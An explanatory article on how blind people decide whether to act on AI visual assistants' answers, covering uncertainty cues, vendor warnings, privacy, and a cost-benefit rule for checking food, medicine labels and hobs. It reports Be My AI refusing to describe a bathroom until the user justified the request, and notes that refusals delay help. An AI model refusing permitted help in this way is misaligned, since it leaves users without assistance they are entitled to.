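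Blind users disagree about what an assistant should do when it is unsure. One of Sakib's interviewees was reluctant to rely on AI because, they said, it will "make up things that aren't there just to give me an answer". Users who feel this way may well prefer an assistant that gives no answer when it would otherwise have to guess.

Others want the guess as long as it comes with a warning. An app once identified the cat of one of Alharbi's participants as a rattlesnake. The participant would have preferred a result like "10% rattlesnake", which would have suggested that something about the colour of the fur had caused the mistake. Another participant thought an accuracy rating for scanned text would save time by showing when to find a human reader.

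Some participants saw little use in ratings. One had too much going on to think about them: "Either it's working or it's not working." Another objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy without the original document to compare against. That is true of any single answer, but developers can test a model's calibration on questions with known answers.

People who want to hear about uncertainty disagree about how it should be expressed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five of the 15 participants preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases such as "poorly supported", and four wanted no indication of support. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", but the description had some of the worst factual errors in the test.

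Some users decide whether to check an answer by how much a mistake would matter. One of Sakib's interviewees would double-check anything about medicine but doesn't care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. One of Tang's interviewees uses AI to choose photographs to share online, where mistaking a palm for another kind of tree makes no difference. Requiring an assistant to be certain before it answers would take away a lot of help that these users find good enough.

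Refusals can also create risks. Be My AI refused to describe a bathroom to another of Tang's interviewees until he explained that he was worried about bumps on the floor. In an example from *CoMet* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, confidently misreading a medicine label could lead to a wrong dose, but refusing to read a legible one could delay access to the instructions.

When an AI assistant declines to answer, the user is worse off if the alternative is asking a stranger. Many of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed hesitated to call volunteers through Be My Eyes, because the quality of help varies and they would have to start again with someone new after spending time on the AI. One had met helpers who assumed that she couldn't do things because of her age. Another said that Be My AI had "drastically cut down" how often he needed to call a volunteer.

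Privacy also affects whether people choose AI or a human. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would rather have an AI than a human read sensitive information, provided that the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would choose the AI. Privacy is more of a concern with prescription labels than with food, and some people may not check a dose they're unsure about because they don't want anyone else to see the label.

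## When to act on an answer and when to check another way

Companies that offer visual assistants mostly tell users not to rely on them for anything dangerous. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI reported that Be My Eyes was warning users not to depend on Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. OpenAI also considered GPT-4V unfit for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous foods.

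The models have improved a lot since then, but Be My Eyes has broadened its warnings. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect in February for new users and in March for everyone else. Users now agree not to rely on Be My AI in emergencies, for prescription doses, for food allergens or for "any other critical purposes that could affect your health or safety". They also agree not to treat it as "the sole decision source" for anything that could hurt someone. An undercooked sausage can make people ill, so these restrictions seem to cover checking whether one is cooked.

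OpenAI's current advice to ChatGPT users is vaguer. *ChatGPT Voice*, its help page for spoken conversations, tells people to check important information but doesn't suggest how a blind person might do so. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* adds that users should always consult a qualified expert before important decisions about health. That makes sense for a change of medication, but it isn't practical for checking whether dinner is cooked.

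Google warns people not to use Guided Vision to get around safely but offers it for nutrition labels, appliance dials and menus, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). InternetUA gives the example of finding a product and then asking for its expiry date. These uses also carry some risk. Someone with diabetes may work out an insulin dose from the carbohydrate figure on a nutrition label, and a misread oven dial can leave a chicken raw in the middle.

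Charities give mixed advice too. In *Apps that make a difference*, the British sight-loss charity Sight Support West recommends Gemini Live as a support tool but not for important decisions. AbilityNet, a charity that helps disabled people use technology, suggests in *How to use the camera with Gemini Live in Android 16* pointing the camera at a bottle of hand sanitiser and asking whether any ingredients might irritate the skin. That is close to the allergen question that Be My Eyes forbids. AbilityNet also says Gemini can draw on its own data and the internet, so a user might hear the usual ingredients of hand sanitiser and mistake them for those on the label, as nearly happened with the chilli-lime seasoning.

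### Warnings that don't reach the user

Chang and colleagues report that ChatGPT's warning about live video vanished quickly and that screen readers, which read a phone's display aloud, could not reach it. A blind user could easily have missed it. OpenAI will withdraw live video on 11 December 2026, when it retires Advanced, the only voice mode that accepts video, and moves its users to Live, which accepts photographs but not video.

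Be My Eyes has taken more care to make its terms accessible. It puts two asterisks at each end of bold passages so that screen reader users know which parts are emphasised. But the terms are long and mostly legal, and few people are likely to think of them while using a phone to check whether food is cooked.

Even a warning that everyone hears is the same for every answer, so the cook can't learn from it that the assistant read the brand name easily but guessed the cooking time. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) reports on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, which found that major commercial systems don't indicate how reliable each answer is. A badly calibrated reliability cue could be worse than none. The review also found that these systems lack "safety-first hazard interrupts", meaning that they don't break off an ordinary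 description to report a danger. The reviewers propose that devices adapt to the task.

Some developers have used human supervision or limits on use instead of warnings. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* offered testers a prototype AI interpreter supervised live by human professionals. Callers could ask for a human at any time, and a human could also step in when a task was beyond the AI, according to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*. Aira excluded outdoor navigation from its pilot, partly for safety, the Braille Monitor reported. These measures protect users better than small print, but professional interpreters cost money, which may be why companies haven't provided one with every free app.

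### What blanket warnings get right and wrong

Be My Eyes has good reasons for a strict warning. It can't inspect each photograph before the AI answers, and nobody has published a figure for how often current models call undercooked meat safe. The company also has a legal motive, since users give up their claims over wrong answers in the same part of the terms. That motive doesn't make the advice bad, but it helps explain why the advice is so broad, because forbidding a fairly safe question deprives the user of help and does the company little harm.

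Many users evidently ignore the advice. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, large minorities relied mostly or entirely on AI for medicine labels and allergens. Be My Eyes seems to expect this, since it urges anyone who breaks the rules to have a human review the answer before acting on it.

Be My AI users can ask a person to review the AI's answer by selecting "Ask More" and then "Call a Sighted Volunteer" in the chat, as Be My Eyes explains. People wearing Meta's glasses can also call a volunteer, according to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*. However, Be My Eyes also forbids using any of its services, including volunteers, for critical purposes that could affect health or safety. Read literally, the terms mean that a cook should have a human review the AI's answer about whether chicken is cooked, but should not ask a Be My Eyes volunteer to do it.

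A volunteer may not be much help with chicken, because a sighted person can't tell by looking at white meat whether it reached 74°C. Checking that takes a thermometer, which Be My Eyes doesn't mention. The terms present human review as the remedy for every kind of mistake.

The most useful phrase in the terms is probably "sole decision source", because it allows people to use the assistant as one source among several. The hard part is deciding when a second source is necessary.

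### Questions to ask before acting

The user can first ask whether any picture could settle the question. If not, it is better to check another way and use the assistant for a part of the job that suits a camera, such as reading a display.

If a picture is enough to answer the question, whether to act on a reassuring answer then depends on what would happen if it were wrong. A warning needs less scrutiny when the precaution is easy. A cook who hears that the chicken looks raw can keep cooking it without finding out whether the assistant was right.

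Finally, the user needs to know what other checks are available and whether they could fail for the same reason as the assistant. Blind cooks already have several. *Aroma*, a study of an AI system for cooking without sight, found that participants relied on touch, smell, sound and memory of where things were. One participant used differences in shape, size and texture, so "if the computer couldn't answer me, I could".

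Aroma let cooks tell it what they felt or smelled so that it could take this into account. That should make its advice more relevant, but the cook loses an independent check. If someone tells an assistant that the chicken smells done and it agrees, its answer may just reflect what they said. A cook who wants two separate checks can ask the assistant before mentioning the smell.

Specialised tools can also provide a check. Holloway's *The Game-Changing Prospect of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American Council of the Blind, lists a device that reads prescriptions, apps that read expiry dates, apps that detect light, and WayAround, which lets people attach their own labels to things. Holloway also points out that many AI services require a subscription or a large one-off payment, which some people on low incomes can't afford.

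### How small the risk has to be

Checking everything would take up much of the time that the assistant saves. A simple rule helps to decide when a check is worth the trouble. Suppose the assistant has called something safe. Let $q$ be the chance that this is wrong, $H$ the average harm from acting on a wrong answer, and $C$ the cost of a check that would catch the error. Acting immediately costs $q \times H$ on average, so it makes sense to skip the check only if:

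$$q \times H < C, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{C}{H}$$

The harm from a wrong answer and the effort of checking must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Suppose using a thermometer takes one minute, one in ten pieces of undercooked chicken makes someone ill, and the illness is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. Eating an undercooked piece then does 500 minutes of harm on average, 500 times as long as the check takes. Skipping the thermometer is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that "safe" is wrong is below 1/500, or 0.2%.

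These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them. If the person eating is frail or has a weak immune system, the harm might be ten times greater, which would lower the limit to 0.02%.

It is hard to show that an assistant meets even the 0.2% limit. Based on the test by Hansen and colleagues, about 0.1% of ChatGPT-4 Vision's "safe" answers would be wrong if one item in 20 were rotten. That is within the limit, but the estimate rests on a single error in 60 pictures of rotten food. The highest error rate compatible with that result would raise the figure to between 0.5% and 0.7%, which is above the limit. The limit for spoiled food may differ from the one for chicken.

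Users can't establish from personal experience that an AI assistant's "safe" answers are reliable enough to act on. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of those answers are wrong, a user would have to check about 1,500 of them and find no mistakes. At one a day, that would take about four years, and the company would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

Checks also differ in the share of errors they catch, $d$, so a check is worth making only when $q \times d \times H$ is greater than $C$. Instead of checking, the user can often avoid the risk altogether by throwing the food away or cooking it longer. The table compares the options for the same chicken, assuming a 5% chance that the assistant is wrong when it says "safe".

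| What the cook does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Eats the chicken | 25 |
| Spends five minutes with a volunteer whose judgement of the colour catches a fifth of errors, then eats it | 25 |
| Uses a thermometer | About 1 |
| Simmers it for ten more minutes, enough to make it safe | 10 |

Calling a volunteer reduces the risk, but the time it takes cancels out the benefit. A cook without a thermometer would do better to leave the chicken on the heat.

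Judging by the table, making checks easier also seems worth some effort. People will use a thermometer more often if it hangs next to the cooker than if it is at the back of a drawer.

### Chicken in the pan

No photograph can show that the middle of a piece of chicken is hot enough, so the assistant shouldn't make this decision. A talking thermometer with a metal probe can measure the temperature and speak it aloud, but it needs to be one made for food, since the talking thermometers Holloway mentions are medical ones.

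The cook can feel the raw meat to find the thickest part, wash their hands, and later push the thermometer probe into that part from the side. If the probe is pushed straight down, its tip may touch the pan, which is much hotter than the meat, and the reading will be too high. It is safer to measure in two or three places and go by the lowest reading. Because bacteria can survive on surfaces that never touched the pan, the cook should also fry every side or finish the chicken in a sauce.

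A timer is useful for deciding when to start measuring the temperature, but it doesn't replace the thermometer, because a thick or half-frozen fillet needs longer than the time given in the recipe. The sound and smell of frying help the cook notice browning and burning, but both can happen while the middle is still raw.

A visual assistant can help by reading the display of an ordinary digital thermometer, which many people own. The cook should ask for the exact characters shown, including the unit, rather than whether the chicken is done, so that expectations about chicken affect the answer as little as possible.

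A misread digit is still dangerous, and some numbers on this kind of display turn into other numbers when they are upside down. The digits 5 and 8 look the same either way up, so 58°C becomes 85°C. A sighted person would notice that the thermometer was the wrong way round, but a blind cook might hear that badly undercooked chicken was more than hot enough.

A raised sticker on the top edge of the thermometer helps to prevent upside-down readings. Taking a second reading about a minute later, with the chicken still on the heat, helps to catch them. For example, 58°C looks like 85 upside down. If the real temperature then rises to 59°C, the display looks like 65, and meat in a hot pan shouldn't have cooled by 20 degrees. A second photograph taken immediately would be a weaker check, because the same mistake could produce the same wrong number.

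The cook can also practise on boiling water, which is close to 100°C except at high altitude. If the assistant reads out a very different temperature, either the thermometer or the reading is wrong.

### Cheese that may be mouldy

A report of mould on cheese deserves more weight than a report of none. If the assistant describes fuzzy green patches on cheddar, the simplest response is to throw the cheese away. The cook should unwrap the cheese and photograph every side in good light before giving any weight to "no mould". Be My AI helps a little by automatically turning on the phone's flash in dim rooms.

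The wording of the question also matters. "Describe the colour and texture of the surface" is better than "Is this all right to eat?" because the answer gives the cook details to compare with what they know, such as whether they bought cheddar or Stilton.

Smell and touch don't depend on the photograph, so a slimy surface or a musty smell is a reason to throw out cheese, even if the assistant described it as safe. People with asthma or a mould allergy should avoid sniffing it closely, though, because mould spores can affect their breathing.

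For a healthy adult, this check doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose eating the cheese if it is mouldy would do harm equivalent to losing 50 minutes on average, and replacing it would take money and effort worth 20 minutes. If the answer "no mould" has a 5% chance of being wrong, you would lose the equivalent of 2.5 minutes on average by eating the cheese and 20 by throwing it away. Smelling it takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing first even if it misses some mould. If it smells normal, it is reasonable to eat the cheese.

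The answer changes for someone who is pregnant or has a weak immune system. If the harm is 5,000 minutes, eating the cheese loses them 250 minutes on average, so throwing it away is clearly better. The main danger for these people is likely to be bacteria such as *Listeria*, which they can't detect from a photograph or by smell. They would do better to go by the type of cheese, the use-by date and how long it has been open.

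An assistant can read the use-by date, but it can't determine when someone opened the packet. The user can record that on the day, with a braille label or one of the tags that Holloway describes. They can then check the date instead of asking the assistant to judge the food from a photograph. The label or tag is reliable only if the user updates it whenever they refill the container.

### A medicine label

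A legible photograph of a medicine label contains the answer, unlike a photograph of chicken, but a small misreading can do great harm. If a wrong dose loses someone 20,000 minutes on average, or about two weeks, and phoning the pharmacy takes ten minutes, the call is worth making unless the assistant is wrong less than 0.05% of the time. No published test shows an error rate close to that low. Even when it only had to name products, GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of clear photographs.

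A person who is unsure of an answer often has no safe default. A cook who is unsure about chicken can keep cooking it, but a patient who is unsure about a tablet may be harmed by taking it or by missing a dose. It is therefore best to arrange another way to check before it is urgently needed.

ScripTalk, the prescription reader on Holloway's list, reads aloud the information on an electronic tag that the pharmacy attaches to the container. The device doesn't use a camera, so blur, glare and the curve of the bottle don't affect it. It would still repeat any mistake the pharmacy made when preparing the tag, so if the description doesn't match what the doctor said, there is reason to phone the pharmacy.

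A patient without a reader can ask the pharmacist what is in each container and mark it at the counter. One rubber band could mean the morning tablets and two the evening ones. The bands work well for telling a few containers apart, but they don't store the instructions, and the patient has to move them when the containers change.

With medicines, the assistant is mostly useful for preparation. It can help find the right box among the shampoo and toothpaste, or read out the pharmacy's phone number, where a mistake usually just means calling the wrong number. If it reads a dose that differs from what the patient remembers, the patient has good reason to call the pharmacist. If the doses match, the patient shouldn't treat this as confirmation if they mentioned the expected dose in their question.

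People who can't reach a pharmacist may have to ask someone sighted to read the label. A friend or trained agent can spell out the medicine's name and strength character by character, then read them again from the box if there is one. It is sensible for the helper to do this before hearing the AI assistant's answer.

### A hob that may be on

A user can usually make a hob, or stovetop, safe in less time than it takes to ask an assistant about it. If the hob has knobs, turning each one to "off" takes a few seconds, and a raised sticker at the "off" position makes it easy to confirm by touch. Suppose that takes six seconds, and leaving a hob on is as bad, on average, as losing 500 minutes. Trusting the assistant instead would then be worthwhile only if it were wrong less than 0.02% of the time.

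A photograph can also be dangerously misleading when gas is flowing from a burner but hasn't lit. There is no flame to see, so an assistant could easily answer that the burner is off. The knob would not be in the off position, and the cook might hear a hiss or smell the gas. Any of these signs should override the assistant's answer.

An electric hob can stay hot enough to burn someone for many minutes after it is switched off, even if its glass surface looks black. A person can often feel the heat by holding a hand well above it, but a ring that feels cool may have only just come on, so this doesn't replace checking the controls.

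Flat hobs with touch controls are the hardest to check, because the buttons feel the same as the rest of the glass. Markers stuck beside the controls help the cook find them but don't show whether the hob is on. A visual assistant can help by reading the panel or describing which indicator lights are lit. An app that detects light might confirm that an indicator is lit, although glare from the ceiling lights could cause a false reading. If the cooker has its own wall switch within easy reach, turning that off cuts the power whatever the panel shows.

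These checks cover only the moment when they are made. Someone can knock a knob a minute later, or a pan can overheat without any warning from the assistant, so the kitchen still needs a working smoke or heat alarm, and a carbon monoxide alarm if the hob burns gas.
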